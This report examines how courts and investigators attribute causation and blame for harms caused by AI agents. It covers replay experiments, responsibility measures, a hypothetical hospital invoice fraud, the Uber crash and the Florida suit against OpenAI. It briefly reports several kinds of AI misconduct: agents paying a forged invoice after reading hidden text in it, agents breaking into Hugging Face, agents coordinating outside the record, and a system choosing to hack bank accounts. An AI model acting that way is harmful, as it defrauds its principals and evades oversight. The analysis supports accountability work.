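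Replays can also vary by chance when the model has not changed. Hosted models can give different answers to the same request even on their most predictable settings, partly because the calculations depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Du and Chen could repeat runs exactly only by using fixed, openly available models and running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. For hosted models, they would report a margin of error and how closely the replayed actions matched the recorded ones.

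The number of replays therefore matters. Suppose the hospital's agents pay the forged invoice in 90 of 100 unaltered replays, and in 82 of 100 without agent A. The difference of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so A may have had no effect. With 1,000 replays of each kind and the same percentages, the margin would be about 3 points, and the investigator could be fairly confident that A had a small effect. If the agents hardly ever paid the invoice in the unaltered replays, the record would probably be missing something important.

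Even thousands of replays show only what would usually have happened, but a court may want to know what would have happened on that particular day, with the same chance events. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that two causal models can both fit a system's recorded behaviour and still imply different answers to that question.

Replays also miss influences that nobody recorded. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of their agents' coordination outside the record, their system could no longer detect 15.7 per cent of the responsibility. It did not shift that share to innocent agents in any of 1,200 trials, but it could no longer fully clear any of them. If a replay is impossible, a claimant needs other evidence of causation, or a legal rule under which the court presumes it.

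### Tracing the payment to company decisions and to training

Replay can also test companies' decisions. An investigator could repeat the hospital's run with a lower payment limit, with the software firm's human approval step switched on, or with a different model. If each change prevents the payment, then the hospital, the firm and the developer each made a decision that was necessary for it, as did the agents that read, approved and paid in series.

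Testing the developer's contribution requires more care, because the agents could have done almost nothing without the model. The useful comparison is with another model the firm could reasonably have used at the time. The older model isn't defective just because a newer one might easily spot the forgery.

Shah's software can swap the model and edit the text it had read, so an investigator can test the model and its deployment separately and then together. Suppose that replays give these results:

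| Model | Instructions | Runs in which the agents pay the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 90% |
| Comparable | Original | 20% |
| Original | Check any new bank details | 15% |
| Comparable | Check any new bank details | 5% |

Changing the model reduces the probability of payment by 70 percentage points, and changing the instructions reduces it by 75. Changing both reduces it by only 85, so the two effects overlap. The Shapley values are 40 points for the model and 45 for the instructions. A better decision by either the developer or the firm would probably have prevented the loss, so we cannot conclude that either one alone caused it.

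A model swap can show that the model mattered, but not which part of its training did. The model may have learned from bad examples, seen too few examples of forgeries, or not been capable enough. A developer could compare saved copies of the model from before and after a stage of training, or train a copy without the suspect data. Training another copy of a large model is expensive, and outsiders seldom have the data or the saved copies. They can often separate the model's contribution from the deployment's, but not trace it to a particular part of the training.

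### How people judge the same events

Judges and jurors may not assess causation the way these measures define it. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Saxena and colleagues compared formal measures with human judgments of responsibility in sequences of decisions by several agents. No formal measure consistently matched the human judgments. Presenting a degree of responsibility to a court as the common-sense answer is therefore risky.

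*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which people in the UK and US rated each party's causal role in a bank hacking from 0 to 100. In the first, a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the system an average of 80 and the user 42. Each was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1 if the hacking needed both the request and the system's choice, but participants evidently also cared about who chose the harmful method.

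The ratings reversed when the user told the system to hack the accounts, with the user scoring 82 and the system 62. But people rated a human higher than an AI system for the same choice. A human who chose to hack after an AI system had asked for money scored about 92, while an AI system that made that choice scored about 80.

Another experiment added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer at about 82 and the AI system at 73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the system's largely unchanged.

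How an investigator describes a system may also affect the result. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's average causal rating fell from 51 to 25, even though the user made the same request in both versions. This is a good reason not to test the formal measures against human judgments as if those judgments were correct. The effect also gives companies an incentive to describe their products as having many parts.

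Earlier research was more favourable to the formal approach. In *Spreading the blame* (2010), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people shared out responsibility better than rival measures. The measure may work better for simple group tasks than for stories about AI systems, where people also consider intentions and autonomy. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several ways of dividing blame and concludes that none is best, because the properties people want conflict.

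### What a cause leaves undecided about blame

An agent or a company can cause a harm without having done anything wrong. Du and Chen show that someone can arrange this on purpose. For example, an insider could program one agent to send a fraudulent payment only after another agent sends a routine message. The fraud would not have happened without that message, so the innocent agent that sent it is a but-for cause. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents using this and a similar trick, and the innocent agent became a full cause of the harm in every one. Their system still did not classify it as culpable, because it had not breached any duty.

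Duties matter even more for omissions. Many safeguards would have stopped the hospital's payment, including some that nobody had reason to install. Du and Chen therefore count a missing action as a possible cause only if someone had a duty to take it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to a checking agent that misses an error it could have caught. The agent should be held responsible only if someone had assigned it that check.

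But a causal analysis cannot establish what the duties were. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. A software firm's decision to leave out human approval could be careless under one standard and normal practice under another, even though its effect on the payment is the same.

Blame also depends on what someone knew. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows whose. The person with the loaded rifle is the only cause of the death and has a degree of responsibility of 1. But each of the ten believed they had a one in ten chance of holding the loaded rifle, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

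One approach assigns responsibility without measuring causal contributions. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever accepts an output is responsible for using it. If a hospital uses a software firm's service that relies on a model, the firm is responsible for acting on the model's replies, and the hospital has the final responsibility for using the service. The rule is simple and does not require replaying the incident. But it puts the most responsibility on the party at the end of the chain, which may have had no practical way to check what it received. Burgess accepts that a supplier's negligence could change how responsibility is divided, and an investigator would then have to find out what the supplier knew and could have done.

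## Showing control, knowledge and failure to act at each link

Once the causes of a harm are known, an investigator can ask what each party controlled, what it knew and how it responded. Most evidence on these points also has an innocent explanation, which the investigator has to rule out before blaming anyone.

System cards and red-team reports matter especially for developers. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's test results and known risks. A red-team report records what happened when testers deliberately attacked the system.

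| Party | Question | Documents | Witnesses | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control | Terms of use, past suspensions of customers, model change logs | Head of the team that enforces the terms | The customer ran its own copy of the model |
| Developer | Knowledge | Test results, drafts of the system card, red-team and abuse reports | Testers; the people they reported to | The tests found a different fault, or tested another version |
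| Developer | Response | Release approvals, notices to customers | Whoever approved the release | No fix was ready, or the fix caused worse faults |
| Integrator | Control | Edit history of the standing instructions, list of tools, approval settings | Engineer on call | The customer had switched the safeguard off |
| Integrator | Knowledge | Support tickets, error reports, alerts | Support staff; other customers | The complaints described mistakes by users |
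| Integrator | Response | Patch records, cost estimates, warnings sent | Product manager | The firm was still testing a fix |
| Deployer | Control | Permissions, spending limits, shutdown procedure | System administrator | The product did not offer the setting |
| Deployer | Knowledge | Vendor notices, staff complaints, audit reports | Auditor; the human overseer | The notice was too vague to act on |
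| Deployer | Response | Incident reports, minutes, changes to limits | Manager in charge | Stopping the system would have hurt other people |
| User | Control | The conversation, the account's permissions | The user | The agent chose the harmful step |
| User | Knowledge | Warnings on screen, training records | The user; the trainer | The screen showed nothing unusual |
| User | Response | Cancelled tasks, messages to the help desk | Colleagues; help desk staff | The user had no way to stop the agent |

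### Who could change or stop the system

The best evidence that a party could have done something is that it had done it before. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering, and three days later the company began withdrawing the update. In a case about a later update, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not withdraw a faulty version quickly.

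The power to set limits in advance is different from the power to stop a run. An agent can pay an invoice in under a second, so a stop button may not prevent the first bad payment but could prevent later ones. Permission settings and edit histories show who could have set limits and who last changed them. The engineer on call is usually a better witness about the power to stop a run than the head of department, because the engineer knows how long a shutdown takes and whether anyone has ever tried one.

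Integrators may reply that the customer switched a safeguard off. The investigator can confirm this from the configuration history, but should also check the default setting. If the safeguard was off when the customer bought the product, and the manual mentioned it only in an appendix, the integrator in effect made the decision for most of its customers.

### Whom the warnings reached

A warning in a company's files proves little until the investigator knows who received it. The tester who wrote it may have had no power over the release, and the manager who approved the release may have seen only a one-line summary. Ticket assignments, distribution lists and minutes show who the warning reached. The person who wrote it can explain how serious they meant it to be and whether anyone replied.

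A warning that reached the right people may not prove that they were careless. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the company released it because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Overruling testers because of other evidence is easier to justify than overruling them to meet a deadline, and an investigator would need the messages from that week to tell which happened.

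Knowledge can also be split between employees. One person at a developer might know that a model obeys commands hidden in documents, and another that a customer uses the model to make payments, without either seeing the danger. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US appeals court held that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Critics object that this can treat a company as knowing about a problem that nobody in it could have recognised. An investigator can avoid depending on either view by recording who knew what and asking why the two employees had no reason or means to talk.

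### Measures that were available and what they cost

A failure to act is easiest to prove when a precaution would have been only a small burden. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is careless if it omits a precaution for which B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose checking new bank details would cost the hospital $3,000 a year in staff time, and a forged invoice for $400,000 arrives on average once in 20 years. In the hospital's replays, an instruction to make this check lowered the chance of payment from 90 to 15 per cent. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.75 × $400,000, or $15,000 a year, which is five times the cost. The estimate of how often such an invoice arrives is the weak point in this calculation. People who know that a harm happened tend to overestimate how likely it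 looked beforehand, so the investigator should take this figure from records from before the incident.

After a harm, a company may withdraw the product, correct it, warn other customers or report to a regulator. These steps show what the company was able to do, but they are weaker evidence that it should have acted sooner, because it may have learned of the danger only from the harm. US federal courts do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them. The courts may admit later repairs to show that a repair was feasible, if the company disputes that it was.

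### General awareness and notice of a particular danger

Knowing that its models sometimes misbehave should not be enough to prove that a developer knew about a particular harm. Every large developer knows this much, so by that standard they would all have known about every harm in advance. The judges in the Rwandan cases rejected similar reasoning when they distinguished between knowing that a country was in chaos and having information about one's own subordinates.

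It helps to match what a party knew with what that knowledge gave it reason to do:

| What the party knew | Example | What it should prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AI models make mistakes | Published research | Testing before release |
| Models of this kind fail in this way | A system card reporting that a model obeys hidden commands | Limits on what an agent can do after reading outside documents |
| This product has failed in this way | A customer's complaint about a forged invoice | A fix, and a warning to other customers |
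| This account or run is going wrong now | An alert about a payment in progress | Stopping the run |

The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU) show why the distinction matters. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT how many deaths would bring national attention, when the student union was busiest and how to operate his gun. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

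This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police, because OpenAI would have needed notice about one particular user to do so. It is a weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT should have handled such questions differently, because OpenAI had reported in 2023 that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. OpenAI's other arguments do not depend on what it knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

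OpenAI had more specific notice before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to press reports, it had banned the shooter's account the previous June over violent content, and employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. An investigator could ask who made that decision, which messages they had read and how the company had treated similar accounts.

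### Developers far from the deployment

A developer that hosts its model can usually cut off a customer, but each request it sees may look ordinary. A request to process a forged invoice looks much like a request to process a real one. But unless the developer has agreed to store nothing, it can compare requests from many customers. If invoices with the same hidden text reach fifty hospitals, each hospital sees one invoice, and the developer may be the only party able to notice the pattern. Its abuse team's records would show whether anyone looked for it.

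A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so the investigator should concentrate on what the developer knew by the release date and whether it could have delayed the release or removed the dangerous ability. A later warning may still give the developer reason to tell users, but it is not evidence that the release was careless.

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position*, ask who is best able to prevent harm from AI agents. They propose using an agent's autonomy, complexity and adaptability to work out which harms its developer could foresee. On this approach, a developer's distance from the final use only partly excuses it. A developer that sells a model for long unsupervised tasks can foresee that nobody will check each step, even if it doesn't know the customer. It can still reasonably leave some precautions to an integrator who knows the task better, provided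 it has told the integrator about the model's weaknesses.

### Overseers who cannot intervene

Deployers often name an employee to oversee an AI system. This can make the system safer, but it also provides someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of the paper's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots handled the plane badly, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at controlling it by hand at high altitude.

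To find out whether an overseer had real control, an investigator can check what the overseer saw, how long they had to decide, whether they could stop the system without permission, and what happened to anyone who had stopped it before. Sometimes the time limit alone settles the question, as when a reviewer must approve 1,200 invoices in an eight-hour day and has 24 seconds for each. A reviewer who has never rejected an invoice may be approving them without checking, or every invoice may have been in order. The deployer could have tested this by planting a few false invoices.

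The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an overseer lacked these, appointing them is evidence against the deployer.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television programme, and video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down.

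The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It could not classify her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crossing. When it predicted a collision, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had added to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one.

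Vasquez had several seconds in which she could have braked, and the NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of its drivers. Uber had put one person alone in a car that usually drove itself, which makes inattention likely, and it seldom checked footage from its driver-facing cameras. The Information later reported that an operations manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn them that the cars were routinely in accidents that caused damage.

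After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on. In simulations with the revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber therefore had practical ways to reduce the danger beforehand.

In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

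An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, so Vasquez is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. But her fault doesn't explain why she alone faced charges. She was much easier to connect to the crash than Uber was, because a video showed what she was doing, while Uber's part consisted of several decisions by different people over many months.

### Officers who are liable without knowing

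Company executives can be even harder to connect to a harm than the company itself. They are normally liable only for wrongs they took part in, so holding a senior post is not enough. The responsible corporate officer doctrine in US criminal law is an exception.

Joseph Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a firm in Buffalo that repackaged drugs and shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act by five votes to four. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments. The jury had convicted him but failed to agree on whether the firm was guilty.

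John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. They wrote to Park about Baltimore and found rodents there again in 1972. Park said he had checked with his staff and did not see what more he could usefully have done. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It held that prosecutors needed to show only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. An officer could argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The earlier trouble in Philadelphia made it harder for Park to argue that he could safely rely on his staff, though it was not needed to prove knowledge.

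The doctrine therefore requires proof of control and failure to act, but not proof of knowledge. It is stricter than the International Criminal Court's rule for military commanders, who are liable only if they at least had reason to find out about the crimes. Penalties are usually light (Park's fine was $250), but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak.

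Courts have mostly confined the doctrine to laws that protect the public from hazards such as unsafe food and drugs. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI in general. The food and drug law does cover medical devices, which include some AI software, so an executive who sells a faulty diagnostic system could already be at risk of liability.

### Florida's case against Sam Altman

Florida is trying to hold an AI executive liable by a different route. On 1 June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under state consumer protection, negligence, product liability and public nuisance law. Nine of the ten counts name Altman personally.

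Florida alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and personally chose which features to release. To show knowledge, it cites warnings from OpenAI's scientists and Altman's public remarks, including one from 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". To show a failure to act, it alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them.

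The 2015 remark is weak evidence, because human extinction is a different danger from a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide. The allegation about the launch is much stronger, because it concerns a particular decision Altman made after a particular request, and the staff who made the request could testify. Two other allegations are also specific. In December 2022 Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. In 2023 he allegedly said that OpenAI's lawyers considered a safety review unnecessary, but the general counsel was "confused where sam got that impression". If true, these would show a careless attitude to safety reviews, but Florida does not tie either to a particular injury.

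Most of these allegations come from press reports, some with anonymous sources. That is normal, because plaintiffs file a complaint before they can demand the defendant's internal records. But Florida will need the records and witnesses themselves to prove its case.

Florida will also have to connect the rushed launch to specific harms. It lists five people who used GPT-4o, and Ikner is not among them. It also relies on OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission concerned the update of 25 April 2025. One of the five, 16-year-old Adam Raine, died two weeks before that update. Earlier versions may have had the same fault, but the admission alone does not prove it.

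OpenAI first moved the case to federal court, arguing that a count based on a federal children's privacy law belonged there, and Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

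*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company supports policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The motion is the latest reported step, and no court has decided whether Altman is personally liable. When Florida filed the suit, it was also conducting a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read Ikner's chat logs, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office).

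The motion cites break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including the one at Hugging Face over which California is suing the company. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, notes that some of them happened without OpenAI's knowledge. Those break-ins may be good evidence that OpenAI monitors its agents poorly, but they make it harder to show that the company knew what its agents were doing at the time. A website hack by an agent is also weak evidence that a chatbot endangers children.

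Altman might also argue that a Florida court has no authority over him because he lives in California. Two founders of another chatbot company argued this in an earlier Florida case, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). They also argued that there was no reason to disregard the company's separate legal status to reach them. Florida's claim that Altman personally took part in the conduct is partly an answer to such arguments.

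### Whether penalising knowledge discourages testing

Florida's motion relies partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed and on public statements in which the defendants supported restrictions. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that testing less, writing less down and saying nothing in public is safer. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) described a similar problem with chemicals. Victims usually have to prove that a product caused their illness, so a manufacturer that never studies its product may be better protected than one that does.

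One reply is that ignorance helps a company only if the law requires actual knowledge. If a company is also liable for risks that reasonable tests would have revealed, it gains little by not running them. Shavell (1992) reached a similar conclusion in an economic analysis, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. But a court must decide which tests were reasonable, and it is easier to prove that a company ignored a report than that it should have commissioned one. Laws can help by making tests compulsory, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose models.

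Another solution could be to protect AI companies that report test failures. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. If a similar rule for AI also kept the reports out of court, however, victims would lose some of their best evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to reduce fines for companies that report promptly but let victims use the reports in claims for compensation.

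Investigators can also reduce the problem by judging how a developer handled the faults its tests found. A large developer may find thousands of faults in a model and be unable to fix them all before release, so an unfixed fault does not prove carelessness. Investigators should ask whether the company ranked the faults sensibly, gave reasons for leaving some unfixed and warned its customers about them. A company that did this is better off with its records than without them.

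### Findings in the hospital case

Suppose the investigation of the forged invoice produces the following evidence.

The software firm's product had a human approval step for large payments that was off by default. Two months before the loss, another customer reported that the agents had paid a forged invoice. The customer attached a trace in which the agents accepted new bank details without checking them, so the firm would struggle to argue that the report looked like a user's mistake. The support desk passed the report to the product manager, who postponed a fix until the next quarter and told no other customers. The evidence of fault is strongest against the firm because it had control and specific notice, and could have emailed customers at almost no cost to tell them to switch the approval step on.

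The hospital's clerks used to telephone suppliers to confirm new bank details, but nobody gave this step to the agents. The finance director had also raised the agents' payment limit from $50,000 to $500,000 to deal with complaints about late payments. The hospital had no warning about this product, but it was probably careless too, because invoice fraud is common and the hospital had dropped an inexpensive safeguard. The director made a poor decision, but there is no evidence that the director ignored a clear warning, so nothing here resembles conscious disregard.

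The developer stated in its system card that the model sometimes accepted forged documents, and recommended that a human approve payments. It had received no complaints about invoices and could not see the hospital's settings. In the replays, a comparable model paid the forgery far less often, so the developer's model contributed to the loss. But the firm chose that model after the developer disclosed the weakness. The evidence does not show that the developer was at fault, though this would change if its internal test results were much worse than those it published.

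The employee who told the agents to "clear the backlog" gave an ordinary instruction, could not change the payment limit and saw only a count of completed invoices. Nothing suggests that the employee was at fault.

The hospital's policy also named an accounts clerk as the agents' human overseer. The clerk could not stop a payment and only received a list of payments the next morning, after the money had gone. Blaming the clerk would make them a "moral crumple zone", a person held responsible for a failure they had little control over. The clerk's appointment counts against the hospital because it had recorded a safeguard that did not exist.

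## Choosing a legal route and meeting its standard of proof

The evidence in the hospital case is strongest against the software firm, but whether the hospital gets its $400,000 back depends on which legal route it takes. Each route requires proof of different links, and some do not cover lost money.

### What each route requires

| Route | What has to be linked | Fatal if missing | Can be missing |
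|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A careless act or omission to the harm | A duty of care, the carelessness, or causation | Intent, or actual knowledge of a danger that a reasonable party would have discovered |
| Product liability | A defect to an injury or to damaged property | The defect, or its link to the damage | Carelessness by the manufacturer, in principle |
| Liability for agents or employees | A wrong by the agent or employee to the principal or employer | The relationship, or proof that the wrong was part of the work | Any fault by the principal or employer |
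| Consumer protection | A misleading statement or unfair practice to the company | The statement or practice | An identified victim, if a public authority is seeking a penalty or an order |
| Public nuisance | A company's conduct to widespread harm to the public | In many courts, control over whatever caused the harm | Which product injured which person |
| Criminal law | A prohibited act and a guilty state of mind to the accused | The state of mind, for most serious crimes | Actual loss, if the charge is an attempt |

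The civil routes usually require proof on the balance of probabilities, but some require more. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, like those the jury awarded against Tesla. German civil judges must be convinced that a fact is true, not just that it is slightly more likely than not.

Negligence looks promising for the hospital because the firm had specific notice of the problem and a cheap way to fix it. The hospital doesn't have to explain why the model accepted the forgery. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault from the event alone. But the hospital's loss is purely financial, and when two companies have a contract, US courts often refuse negligence claims for such losses and leave them to the contract.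 If the contract limits the firm's liability to a year's fees of $60,000, the hospital may recover only that much, even with strong evidence.

In the United States, product liability would fail for the same reason, since the forged invoice injured nobody and damaged no property. It also depends on fault more than is commonly thought. The policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that influential guidance for US judges changed in 1998, and that a claim about a faulty design now usually depends on whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits. This test is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

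Consumer protection and public nuisance claims are better suited to public authorities than to the hospital. An attorney general who shows that a company misled customers about safety may win a penalty without tracing any particular injury. This is one attraction of consumer protection laws for Florida in its suit against OpenAI. Nuisance claims can fail if the defendant did not control the product when it caused harm. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. A developer that hosts its model would find it harder to argue that it lacked control than one that has published the weights.

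The forger committed fraud, but a prosecutor could not convict the software firm of fraud merely for being careless. State of mind also matters when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires intent. Intent is hard to prove if nobody told the agent to break in.

### A chatbot, a search summary and a screening tool

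An employer's liability for its employees does not directly apply to AI, because a system that is not a legal person cannot be an employee or commit a wrong of its own. Courts have avoided this difficulty by treating the system's output as the company's own act, or the vendor as the agent.

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812. The tribunal read Air Canada's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in *AB 316* (2025), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy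 and Consumer Protection). Moffatt did not have to show who had built the chatbot or why it made the mistake. The decision does not bind other courts, though lawyers cite it often.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". Schneier wrote within weeks of the ruling and did not treat it as settled. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower. Google trained the model, built the product and ran it, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between companies.

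In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggests that no human read the application. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their usual task of rejecting candidates. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, so Mobley could sue the vendor directly. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

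Workday's role as an agent depends on what its customers delegated to it. A developer can influence an AI agent without the user's knowledge, for instance by configuring a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes work by the law professor Christina Lee, who calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them. Hidden instructions of this kind are good evidence that the developer had control, but courts may not yet have a rule that imposes a duty on that basis.

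### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

It still leaves the claimant to prove the rest of the case. Defendants can present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that another person or organisation was at fault. The hospital's software firm could not argue in court that its agents had paid the invoice on their own initiative, but it could argue that the hospital had raised the payment limit and stopped telephoning suppliers. If a jury assigned 40 per cent of the fault to the hospital, the award for a $400,000 loss would be $240,000, before any limit in the contract.

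The exception for foreseeability may be large. A developer cannot argue that "the agent did it", but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do it. A judge will have to distinguish between these two arguments. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had hoped that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

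Under AB 316, a claimant in a negligence case must still prove negligence, so TechNet, an industry group, seems wrong to have warned that the bill could amount to strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as removing a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed. If so, AB 316 changed little, though it may save claimants the cost of arguing against the defence.

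In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when one company's agent calls a second company's agent, which calls a third's. The wording seems to take the defence away from all three. Srinivasan's stronger argument is that a court could not divide the fault without a record of what passed between the agents. Srinivasan also proposes a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise.

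### The EU's rules on evidence and presumptions

The European Union has done more to reduce the claimant's burden. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software was a product.

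A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, even if a newer model would have avoided the error.

Suppose that a woman in Munich starts using an AI app in 2027 to calculate her insulin doses. It recommends ten times her usual dose, and she collapses. The directive would help her in four ways:

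1. **Disclosure.** If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot and her medical records, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
2. **Presumed defect.** The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
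3. **Presumed causation.** Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if damage of this kind is typical of such a defect. A collapse is typical of an insulin overdose.
4. **Excessive difficulty.** If the disclosed records still leave her with excessive difficulties, for example because nobody can explain the model's output, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what is presumed is likely.

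The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, its log might show that she entered 40 grams of carbohydrate as 400, although she could reply that a safe app would have asked her to confirm the number.

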